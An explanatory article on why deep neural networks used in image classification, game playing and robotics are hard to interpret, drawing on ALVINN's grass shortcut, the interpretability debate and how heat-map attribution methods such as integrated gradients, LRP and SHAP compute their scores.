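# Deep neural networks in image classification, game playing and robotics: the transparency problem

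## How networks with many hidden layers work and why they are hard to explain

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. People lay out the steps, but a training procedure sets the numbers used in them by making adjustments over many examples. These networks label images, play games and steer robots better than any program written by hand. The transparency problem is that nobody wrote down the rules a trained network follows, and recovering them is hard, even for someone who can read every number in the network.

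An early case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. A person drove the van for a few minutes while a computer took in camera images and the driver's steering, and a network was then trained to reproduce the steering. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, his doctoral thesis on the system, describes a network trained on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It drove for about four miles before the van came to a bridge with barriers along the edge of the road and swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to step in.

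To find the cause, Pomerleau compared the network's steering with a human driver's on 180 test images. On the 32 that showed a guardrail, the average error was more than double the error on the whole set. He then drew the strength of every connection from the camera image into the network as a grid of light and dark squares. Many of the strong connections came from the upper corners of the image. In the training images the upper left corner had always contained grass, but there was no grass on the bridge. The size of the grass patch had been a good guide to steering because a bigger patch meant the van was further left and needed to turn more to the right.

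*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 Scientific American article, gives a slightly different version, in which Pomerleau is in a Humvee on city streets and finds the fault by testing the software with various visual stimuli. The bridge and the grass appear in both accounts. The thesis was written at the time, so it is probably more reliable on the details.

ALVINN was not a deep network, since it had only one hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output whose values nobody specifies. The first version, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, had 29 hidden units, and the version in his thesis had four. He also tried networks with no hidden layer, with two, and with up to 70 hidden units, but none did significantly better. In a lecture also titled *ALVINN*, Waibel counts 3,994 weights in the four-unit version. So a network's own maker can fail to notice that it has learned a dangerous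 rule, even if the network is not deep and is tiny by present standards. Pomerleau did eventually find the rule, and he took this as evidence that neural networks "are not just black boxes". How far his success carries over to larger networks depends on how they work.

### Units, layers and training

A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for those inputs. A common function for hidden layers is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of units that take their inputs from the previous row. A network is usually called deep if it has two or more hidden layers.

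Take a toy network that receives the brightness of a left and a right pixel and should give the probability that the left one is brighter. It has two hidden layers of two ReLU units each. Its single output unit uses the sigmoid curve, 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any total z into the range from 0 to 1. With the left pixel at 0.8 and the right at 0.2, the forward pass runs as follows:

- First hidden layer: a₁ = ReLU(1 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2) = 0.6, and a₂ = ReLU(−1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = ReLU(−0.6) = 0. Both biases are zero.
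- Second hidden layer: b₁ = ReLU(2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 − 0.2) = 1.0, and b₂ = ReLU(−1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0 + 0.5) = ReLU(−0.1) = 0.
- Output: sigmoid(3 × 1.0 − 2 × 0 − 1) = sigmoid(2), or about 0.88.

This toy network has 15 parameters, ten weights and five biases, and it is easy to follow because a person chose them. In a real network, the parameters start as random numbers. Training uses a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. For each parameter, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step downhill, replacing w with w − η × slope, where η is the learning rate, and repeats. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one sweep from the output back to the input.

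Suppose the right answer in the toy example is 1. With the usual cost for yes-or-no outputs, the slope at the output unit's total is the prediction minus the answer, 0.88 − 1 = −0.12. The slope for the weight of 3 on b₁ is −0.12 times the activation of b₁, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises from 3 to about 3.012. One layer back, the weight of 2 between a₁ and b₁ has a slope of −0.12 × 3 × 0.6, so it rises to about 2.02. The weights leading out of a₂ and b₂ do not change, because those activations were zero. Training repeats this arithmetic many thousands of times. As 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* points out, the programmer writes an algorithm for adjusting the weights but never one for recognising digits.

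artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, shows what this does to readability even at the smallest scale. The task is "if x then y else z", where all three are true or false (1 or 0). A person can solve it with two hidden units, ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 when x and y are both true, and ReLU(−x + z), which is 1 when x is false and z is true. The output is "yes" if either is on. Gradient descent on the same small network produced this instead:

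- h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
- h₂ = ReLU(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
- output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

The learned version is accurate to within 1% in the worst case. One can work out what it does by patiently checking the eight possible inputs against its eleven parameters. The output starts at "yes" (the 4.95), h₁ pushes it to "no" unless x is false and z is true, and h₂ cancels that push when x and y are both true. This method is correct, but it is not the one a person would write, and according to the chapter, other training runs can end with quite different weights.

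### Reading 109,386 numbers

A small classifier for handwritten digits might take images of 28 × 28 pixels, which makes 784 inputs, and have hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and ten outputs, one per digit. The first hidden layer has 784 × 128 weights and 128 biases, or 100,480 parameters. The second has 128 × 64 + 64 = 8,256 parameters, and the output layer has 64 × 10 + 10 = 650, for a total of 109,386. Reading them all at one per second would take about thirty hours and would not show how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

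Besides being numerous, the weights have no meaning individually. The effect of a single weight, say 0.03 from a pixel near the middle to the 57th unit, depends on the other 783 pixels, on whether the unit's total is above zero for this image, and on the 64 weights leading out of the unit. Different weights can also produce the same outputs. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights going out leaves every output unchanged. For any one image, the calculation reduces to a weighted sum of pixels, but the weights in that sum depend on which of the 192 hidden units are above zero, and there are up to 2^192 combinations.

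Printing out the activations as well does not help much. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American in 2017 (*Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*) that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node, and that this would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". The largest networks at that time had close to a trillion parameters.

ALVINN's four hidden units were relatively easy to interpret because each connected directly to the image, so Pomerleau could draw its weights as a picture. The weights of a unit in a second hidden layer cannot be drawn this way because they connect to other hidden units, which have no labels. To interpret that unit, a researcher must first interpret the units below it. Networks with one hidden layer were already hard to explain, and this dependence is the main difficulty that depth adds.

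### Classifiers, game players and robots

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures. In a convolutional network, the same small grid of weights slides across the image, so a pattern such as an edge produces the same response wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, in each layer, recomputes every patch as a weighted mixture of all the patches, using weights that depend on the image. In both designs, the last layer gives one score per label. Deep neural networks took over the field after 2012, when a team led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto far surpassed other AI methods in a contest to classify photographs from a database of 1.2 million, according to Scientific American. The labels used in training identify what is in each picture but not which part of the picture shows it.

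A game-playing program has a policy, which maps what it observes to what it does, and it usually learns from reward, such as a point for winning. In self-play, it plays against copies of itself. Training makes the moves that led to wins more likely, so no person has to say which moves were good, and the program can learn to play in ways that experts do not recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's DeepMind, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled observers. "We still can't explain it," Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, told Scientific American a year later. AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations, so even a full understanding of its networks would only partly explain a move.

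A robot policy turns camera images or other sensor readings into movements, and it can learn from reward or from demonstrations. ALVINN, which steered a van, learned from demonstrations. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of getting back to it. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood elsewhere on the road, and corrected the steering direction to match. Learning a new road then took about five minutes at four miles per hour. Unlike a classifier, a robot changes its next input with each output, so a small steering error makes the next image slightly less familiar, which can lead to another error.

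### Where the difficulty comes from

Opacity is the condition in which people cannot tell why a system gave its output, even with full access to its parameters. Transparency is the degree to which a given person can find out what the system does and why. The most basic cause of opacity is that nobody specified the rules. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of a standard textbook, the training examples specify what the output layer must produce at each point, but not what the other layers should do. Pomerleau counted this as an advantage, since "the data, not the programmer" determined which features of the image mattered, including the grass patch.

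Networks are also hard to explain because a unit seldom has only one function. Pomerleau found a hidden unit that responded to roads slightly left or slightly right of centre and supported a turn in either direction. In another network, two of the four hidden units seemed to do only harm, because they reduced the output for the correct steering direction almost everywhere. He worked out their function only when he saw that they also reduced the outputs for incorrect directions, which the other two units did not suppress on gentle bends. Units with several unrelated meanings are common in larger networks too.

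A network's score also does not show which strategy it uses. On a road where grass and lane markings are always present, a network that steers by the grass does as well as one that steers by the lane markings. Training on such a road can produce either network, because gradient descent only reduces error. Researchers now call a cue like the grass a shortcut, and they have found shortcuts in many high-scoring systems.

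Inspecting the weights may not reveal such a fault, even to someone looking for it. Pomerleau deliberately trained one network on a road without left turns and found it difficult to tell from the weight diagram that anything was wrong. A method he called sensitivity analysis did reveal the fault. He fed the network images with the road at every position and angle, and plotted how strongly it activated the correct output. The plot had an obvious gap where the left turns should have been. He acknowledged that this works because driving has a couple of dimensions that can be varied smoothly, and that other tasks, such as recognising speech or written characters, may not have any.

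### Explanation, trust and accountability

Complaints about opaque networks tend to run together three concerns that can come apart.

An explanation is an answer to someone's question about why a system gave an output. Whether it is a good one depends on who is asking. Winfield, again in Scientific American, gives the example of a care robot, whose elderly owner, safety tester and accident investigator need to know different things. An explanation can also be plausible but wrong. "The van turned because the road bends" would have satisfied most passengers in ALVINN's van, but it was not faithful, meaning that it did not match what caused the output inside the system.

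Trust means that people rely on the system, and it is useful when they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. A good track record can support this kind of trust without any explanation. Joel Dudley, whose group at Mount Sinai in New York built a network that predicts diagnoses from health records, told Scientific American that the black box worried him less so long as clinical trials could show the models to be safe, and that many drugs are black boxes too. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for a track record. A digit classifier trained by artint.info was 97.0% accurate on new images, but its worst mistakes came with far more extreme probabilities than the images justified.

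Accountability is the obligation of identifiable people or institutions to answer for what a system did and to bear the consequences. Even a perfect explanation of a crash would not settle who is liable for it, but opacity still makes accountability harder. Ellie Dobson, a data scientist, remarked in Scientific American that if something went wrong after a decision on interest rates, the Bank of England could not say "the black box made me do it". Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, used to ask analysts whether they would use an AI model that forecast weapons tests or disease outbreaks. Scientific American reports that they were keen, provided they could explain the model to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense. They wanted the explanation partly because they would have to answer for the forecast.

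### Extending, generalising and correcting

Designers also have a stake in transparency, because they have to change the systems they build. To write a road follower by hand, as Pomerleau describes it, a programmer decides which features matter, writes detectors for them, and writes a procedure that turns their positions into a steering direction. If the van misbehaves, the programmer can find the faulty line and change it. But Carnegie Mellon's vision groups needed many months to reach a level of performance that Pomerleau's network reached after half an hour of training. Their program did, however, drive the same path at twice the speed.

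A programmer extending the van's code to avoid obstacles can write a new routine and leave the road-following code unchanged. Training a network further, by contrast, can disturb its existing abilities, because each update can change every weight. Pomerleau warned that a long straight stretch at the end of a training session would make a network "forget" how to take curves. To handle obstacles, he trained a second network on laser range images and combined the two with a hand-written rule that anyone could read: follow the road network unless the obstacle network outputs a sharp turn.

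A network generalises when it works in conditions it was not trained on. ALVINN did this well in some respects. A network trained in any one of sunshine, cloud or rain could also drive in the other two. It failed in snow, and Pomerleau could explain why. A road is normally brighter than its surroundings in the processed camera image, but snow reverses that. A hand-written program would probably check for a brighter road in one comparison, which a programmer could relax. In the network, the assumption was spread across the connections from the whole image, and the remedy was to train on pictures of both conditions together. This took significantly longer when Pomerleau tried it with simulated roads.

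Correcting a system means removing a fault without causing others. Pomerleau knew that the network was relying on the grass, but he could not fix this by deleting a line of code. He first tried a standard remedy, adding random speckle to the training images so that the network could not depend on their quirks, but this made the steering worse. The speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible, so the network came to depend on the grass even more. He then succeeded by imitating the kind of change that had caused the trouble. On three out of four presentations of a training image, the software added, recoloured or removed one solid shape, usually near the upper corners, as if a guardrail or a passing car had appeared or gone. The retrained network relied mainly on the line marking the left edge of the lane. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles on the same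 highway without help, until the width of the road changed and it had trouble steering again.

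## Arguments over whether an unexplained decision is a problem

Pomerleau could repair ALVINN because he found out why it had swerved at the bridge. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how often people need to know why a network made a decision. Some think people shouldn't rely on a decision that nobody can explain, at least where lives or liberty are at stake. Others think thorough testing is enough, since people already rely on medicines whose workings nobody understands. Most of the debate concerns medicine and criminal justice. Its arguments apply to image classifiers with little change, but less directly to game-playing systems and robots.

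### What "opaque" means

Jenna Burrell set out three sources of opacity in a 2016 paper, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) restates them for medicine. A company or government may keep a system's workings secret. The person using the system may lack the technical knowledge to follow them. Or the system may be too large and too unlike human reasoning for anyone to follow. Publishing the code deals with secrecy and hiring an expert makes up for a lack of knowledge, but neither does much about the third source, which is the main obstacle with deep networks.

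A model can be opaque because it is secret or because of its scale, and the two are easy to confuse. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is a standard example of a black box. But *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that experts designed it by hand, and that people could probably follow it if the company published it. An image classifier with published weights is opaque because of its scale, even though nothing about it is secret.

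The word "interpretable" is no clearer. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used it for quite different things and often left it undefined. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is useful information that people extract from a model afterwards, such as a caption, a heat map or a set of similar examples. He then splits transparency into three properties:

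- A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A network with 15 parameters passes this test, and one with 109,386 does not.
- It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has a meaning of its own. Pixels do, but most hidden units do not.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people can prove things about its training, for example that training will always arrive at the same solution. They can do this for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, but not for deep networks.

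A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to simulate than a compact network, so Lipton rejects the blanket claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. To match a network's accuracy, engineers often have to give a linear model elaborate hand-made features that no longer make sense to people, whereas the network uses pixels, which people can understand.

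The same system can be opaque to one person and transparent to another, just as the quality of an explanation depends on who is asking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things the person could cite to explain the output, which may be weights or features of the world, such as grass.

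Zednik sorts people by four kinds of question, which he takes from David Marr's work on explaining vision. An operator mostly asks *what* the system outputs for a given input. People who act on the output, people affected by it and regulators mostly ask *why*, meaning which features of the world the output tracks. Developers ask *how* the internal steps produce the output and *where* in the hardware they happen, because they have to change the system. ALVINN does not fit this scheme perfectly. Pomerleau, its developer, did look inside the network, but to repair it he needed the answer to a why-question, which was that the steering tracked the grass. A passenger or a regulator could have used the same answer. Zednik argues more broadly that many people need to examine the world a system learned from and may never need to examine its internal workings.

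### Why a good test score may not be enough

Classifiers are usually judged by how many errors they make on examples held back from training. Lipton argues that people ask for explanations when this score leaves out something they care about. That may be a quality that is hard to measure, such as fairness, or how well the system works in conditions that differ from the test.

One of his examples, from Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively and fewer of them died. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, asthmatics would have received less of it, and the pattern would no longer have held. Testing the model on held-out records would not have revealed the problem, since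 those records contained the same pattern. A doctor who could see that the model associated asthma with lower risk would probably have objected at once.

A good reply is that the model correctly answered the question it was trained on, which was who dies under current treatment. Using it to answer a different question would be the mistake, and a trial of the model in its new use would expose that. But the people designing the trial would need some reason to suspect the problem, and the trial would put asthmatic patients at risk to discover something they could have found beforehand by inspecting the model. Testing ALVINN on images from the road it trained on would likewise not have revealed its fault, because those images would also have contained the grass.

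Marcus (2018), a psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, makes a more limited argument about engineering in *Deep Learning*. He thinks opacity might not matter if a system is robust and self-contained, but that transparency could be crucial for debugging when the system is part of a larger one. Developers can identify a value in a network only by its position, such as unit 57 of the second layer, whereas a variable in an ordinary program has a name such as "last_character_typed". If a robot drops a cup, the cause might be the camera, the network that recognises cups, the planner or the gripper, and an engineer who cannot tell what the network was responding to will have trouble working out which.

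Marcus also cites the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, who compared trained networks with aircraft engines. Engineers build complex machines from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee, but trained networks come with no comparable guarantee. In the same paper Marcus suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall, which later progress has shown to be wrong. The debugging argument does not depend on that forecast, and it may matter more as people build capable networks into larger systems. Engineers can partly address this problem by testing each network separately and restricting what it controls, as Pomerleau did with the readable rule that chose between his road and obstacle networks. This helps them find the faulty part, but not necessarily the fault inside it.

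### Building models that people can follow

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that high-stakes decisions need explanations but rejects the most common way of providing them, which is to train a black box and then build a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that nobody would need the black box if the second model matched it completely, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and its readers do not know which ones.

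An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has studied. A second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, but that rule would be a false explanation of the first model, which never used race.

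*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that approximations can be useful because they can improve users' working understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments can test these claims because they are about effects on people, and an explanation could have all three effects without being fully faithful.

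Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which describes the field roughly as it stood in 2018, think the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. They call an explanation introspective if it comes from the process that made the decision, and a rationalisation if something else produced it afterwards. They want introspective explanations for accident investigations and legal compliance. When a service robot has surprised its user, they think a rationalisation is enough, and that one the user will readily accept may be better than the truth. Lipton had already warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones, much as college admissions staff have cited "leadership" or "originality" in decisions that disguised discrimination. His warning seems right for robots. Sheh and Monteath do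 require the rationalisation to fit the robot's behaviour wherever users are likely to see it, but the dangerous faults may well appear elsewhere.

Rudin's alternative is an interpretable model, one whose form people restrict from the start so that they can follow its reasoning. For data in tables, her group has a program called CORELS, which searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

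fraction of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules that use only age, sex and number of previous offences. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The length of COMPAS also makes data-entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a chance of 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, of containing at least one error.

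Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable, though many researchers believe this. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data, and her team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, interpretable models did as well as black boxes. Rudin also argues that a finite set of data usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and that if this collection is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. She presents this argument as a theory that may or may not hold.

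Rudin's evidence is good for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, but this evidence does not extend to raw images. She acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains with images and that a short list of rules about pixels would make no sense. Her evidence for images is "This looks like that", a network from her own group that adds a layer near the end of an ordinary deep network. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype. A weighted sum of these similarities decides the label, so the prototypes are part of the computation. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from.

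This result is encouraging, but it does not show that a network can be made interpretable without losing accuracy, because the layers below the prototypes are still opaque. A person can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched their colour, their outline or the blur behind them. Hatherley and colleagues, following Rudin and her co-author Joanna Radin, cite three studies to support the claim that interpretable designs can keep their accuracy even in computer vision. Judging by their titles, only the prototype network study is about recognising images, and the other two are about sequences and brain recordings. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that designers can make the last stage of an image classifier readable with little loss of accuracy. Engineers have also tried this approach for driving.

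Rudin limits her demand for interpretable models to high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial she co-wrote, lists image classification on the internet among the low-stakes uses for which the field developed. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes that nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable methods are. Even the stricter rule would allow a deep network in a robot's vision system if no interpretable model could match its accuracy.

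### Relying on tested systems

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine accuracy should usually take priority over explanation. Hatherley and colleagues, who disagree with him, report his main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

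The history of medicine gives this argument some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they had a theory of why removing more tissue should prevent breast cancer from returning. This convincing theory made a harmful practice harder to question, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that the comparison with drugs shows only that doctors need not refuse opaque systems, and that doctors could still have reasons to prefer systems they understand. An accurate system does not help patients if clinicians ignore it, and experts are prone to reject an algorithm's advice, especially if they have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious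 regions for them to judge. So a less accurate system that clinicians understand might help patients more. On the other side, Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in health care than in other settings.

London can accept much of this, because he wants trials that measure how patients fare. If clinicians ignore an opaque system, such a trial should show it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how the trials would turn out.

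Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a drug stays the same from one batch to the next, whereas a company may retrain a network, and a new camera may change its input. Marcus expects deep learning to work best in very stable settings such as the board game Go, whose rules never change. Testing gives strong evidence of a Go program's reliability, since the program can play millions of games under the same rules it will meet in use. It gives weaker evidence for a robot in a street or a kitchen, where conditions can differ from those in the tests.

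Ruling out rare failures also takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result covers only conditions like those in the trials.

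Juan Durán and Nico Formanek generalized the case for reliability in a 2018 paper about computer simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. They argue that researchers can likewise be justified in trusting an opaque computation if they have good grounds to think it reliable. They name four kinds of grounds, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation step by step: checks of the program against its design and against measurements, checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions, the track record of similar programs, and expert judgement.

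A difficulty for reliabilists is that a process is reliable only within some range of conditions, and somebody has to choose the range. ALVINN was reliable only where the highway had grass beside it, and Pomerleau could identify that limit only after he knew what the network was using. A reliabilist can correctly answer that tests with altered roadsides would have found the limit without anyone examining the network's workings, but somebody would have had to think of those tests. Writing later with Karin Jongsma about medical AI, Durán also argued that reliability can justify believing a result but does not by itself justify acting on it.

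In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal. Like Lipton, she thinks the word lacks a precise meaning, but she goes further and argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other aims, such as detecting discrimination, and should pursue those aims by whatever means work best. An auditor who suspects a hiring model of discrimination, for example, can compare its decisions across groups or examine its training data. This is good advice for faults that people can name in advance, but it helps less with faults nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what to test for.

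*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) goes further and reads Lipton as a "structural idealist", someone who thinks people construct the structure they find in a network to serve their purposes, rather than discovering something independent of them. On that reading, whether a network is interpretable would always depend on somebody's aims. The support for this reading is rather thin, since it relies heavily on Lipton's remark that people demand interpretability when a model's formal objectives do not match their real goals. The remark explains why people want explanations, but not whether an explanation can be true. For example, whether the missing grass caused ALVINN to swerve does not depend on anyone's reasons for asking.

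### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

In a 2019 paper, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. They write, as quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations and processing logic", and that people often hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. A driver can say why she braked but cannot report what her visual system did. If society licenses drivers and doctors based on training, exams and track records, it seems inconsistent to demand more of a machine. Lipton accepts the premise that people are opaque too, noting that they have none of the three kinds of transparency he describes.

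Zednik reads Zerilli and colleagues as denying that opacity stops anyone except developers from doing their job. He objects that regulators cannot do their job if they cannot find out whether a loan model penalises applicants born abroad. His example shows that opacity causes problems, but not that a machine's opacity is worse than a person's, because a loan officer's prejudice can also be hard to detect.

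A better reason to treat machines differently is that they make different mistakes from people. Lipton suggests that people lose little by handing over control to a model that errs where they would err anyway. If the model fails on cases that people find easy, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge. An examiner can learn a lot about a human driver from a short test, but would learn much less about a network, because the examiner already knows roughly how people behave in situations the test leaves out. Copies of a network also share its faults, so one undiscovered fault can affect a whole fleet of cars.

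Sheh and Monteath's distinction suggests another reason why it may be reasonable to ask more of machines than of people. Nobody has access to the true account of most human decisions, so people settle for a plausible one. A complete record of a machine's computation is available, even if nobody can yet make sense of it. These arguments don't settle who should answer for a machine's mistakes, a worry that philosophers call the responsibility gap.

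A system's autonomy probably matters too. In a 2025 review of the arguments in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction is sensible, but it creates a difficulty for robots. A doctor can consider a classifier's label before anyone acts on it, whereas a steering network has usually acted before anyone could ask for a reason. A Go program also acts on its own, but its bad moves harm nobody.

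### What is left to evidence

Much of this dispute is empirical. Rudin's case against after-the-fact explanations would be much weaker if researchers could show that some of these explanations correctly identify what caused the output. They can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the output changes, or by planting a known fault in a network and seeing whether the explanation reveals it.

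The arguments of London, Krishnan, and Durán and Formanek all depend on testing to find dangerous faults before a system is in use. These arguments would be weaker if networks with excellent scores often relied on cues like the grass, and if people usually discovered this by looking inside the networks rather than by running more tests.

Hatherley and colleagues, like the defenders of post-hoc explanation, expect people to make better decisions when they have some understanding of a system. But an explanation could also lead to worse decisions by making a wrong answer more convincing. Only studies of doctors, drivers and developers at work can show which effect is larger, which may differ between these groups.

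## What heat-map explanations compute and what has been proved about them

The most common explanation added to an image classifier after training is a heat map, a copy of the picture with the most important areas highlighted. It is made with an attribution method, which gives each pixel a score for its share in the output. Rudin objected that after-the-fact explanations may not match what the network does. Mathematicians can examine part of this objection without experiments, because each attribution method is a formula and they can work out what its scores do and don't imply.

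### How the methods score pixels

Most methods explain a single number, usually the total at the output unit for one label before a sigmoid or similar function turns it into a probability.

The simplest score is the plain gradient. Backpropagation, which training uses to find the slopes for the weights, can continue to the image and compute how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A pixel with a steep slope, up or down, gets a high score. Samek and Müller (2019) point out in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that this explains a change in the prediction, not the prediction itself. This matters where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At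 x = 2 the slope is zero, so the only input gets a score of zero. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added.

Grad-CAM works further up the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer produces a coarse grid of activations, perhaps 7 × 7, which shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each filter a weight, which is the average slope of the label's score with respect to the activations in that filter's grid. It then takes the weighted sum of the grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. With a 7 × 7 grid and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so the map can pick out a region but not a thin line.

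Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and his colleagues at Google introduced, deals with flat spots by comparing the image with a baseline, usually an all-black picture. It fades the baseline gradually into the image, computes the gradient at each stage, and adds the gradients up. For pixel i of image x, with baseline x′ and network F, the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

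where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 gradient calculations. For the network that levels off, the path from 0 to 2 includes the stretch where the output was climbing, and the input gets a score of 1. The factor in front has an awkward consequence, which is that with a black baseline any black pixel gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to the black cat that the network recognised.

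Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, a unit i with activation aᵢ, connected by weight wᵢⱼ to unit j above, receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

So each unit hands its relevance down in proportion to what the units below contributed to its total. The relevance in every layer must add up to the same amount:

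Σ R (pixels) = Σ R (first hidden layer) = … = f(x).

LRP is cheap, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It usually cuts the image into patches, makes many versions with some patches greyed out, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output based on which patches are visible, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Each patch's score is its coefficient in the linear model. Samek and Müller report that this took several minutes per image for a large network of the time.

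SHAP scores pixels using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Starting with every pixel absent, the method restores them one at a time and records how much the network's output changes as each returns. A pixel's score is its average change over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ subsets of d pixels, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls generally infeasible for d above 20. A common shortcut, KernelSHAP, runs the network on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that would give the exact Shapley values if it used every subset.

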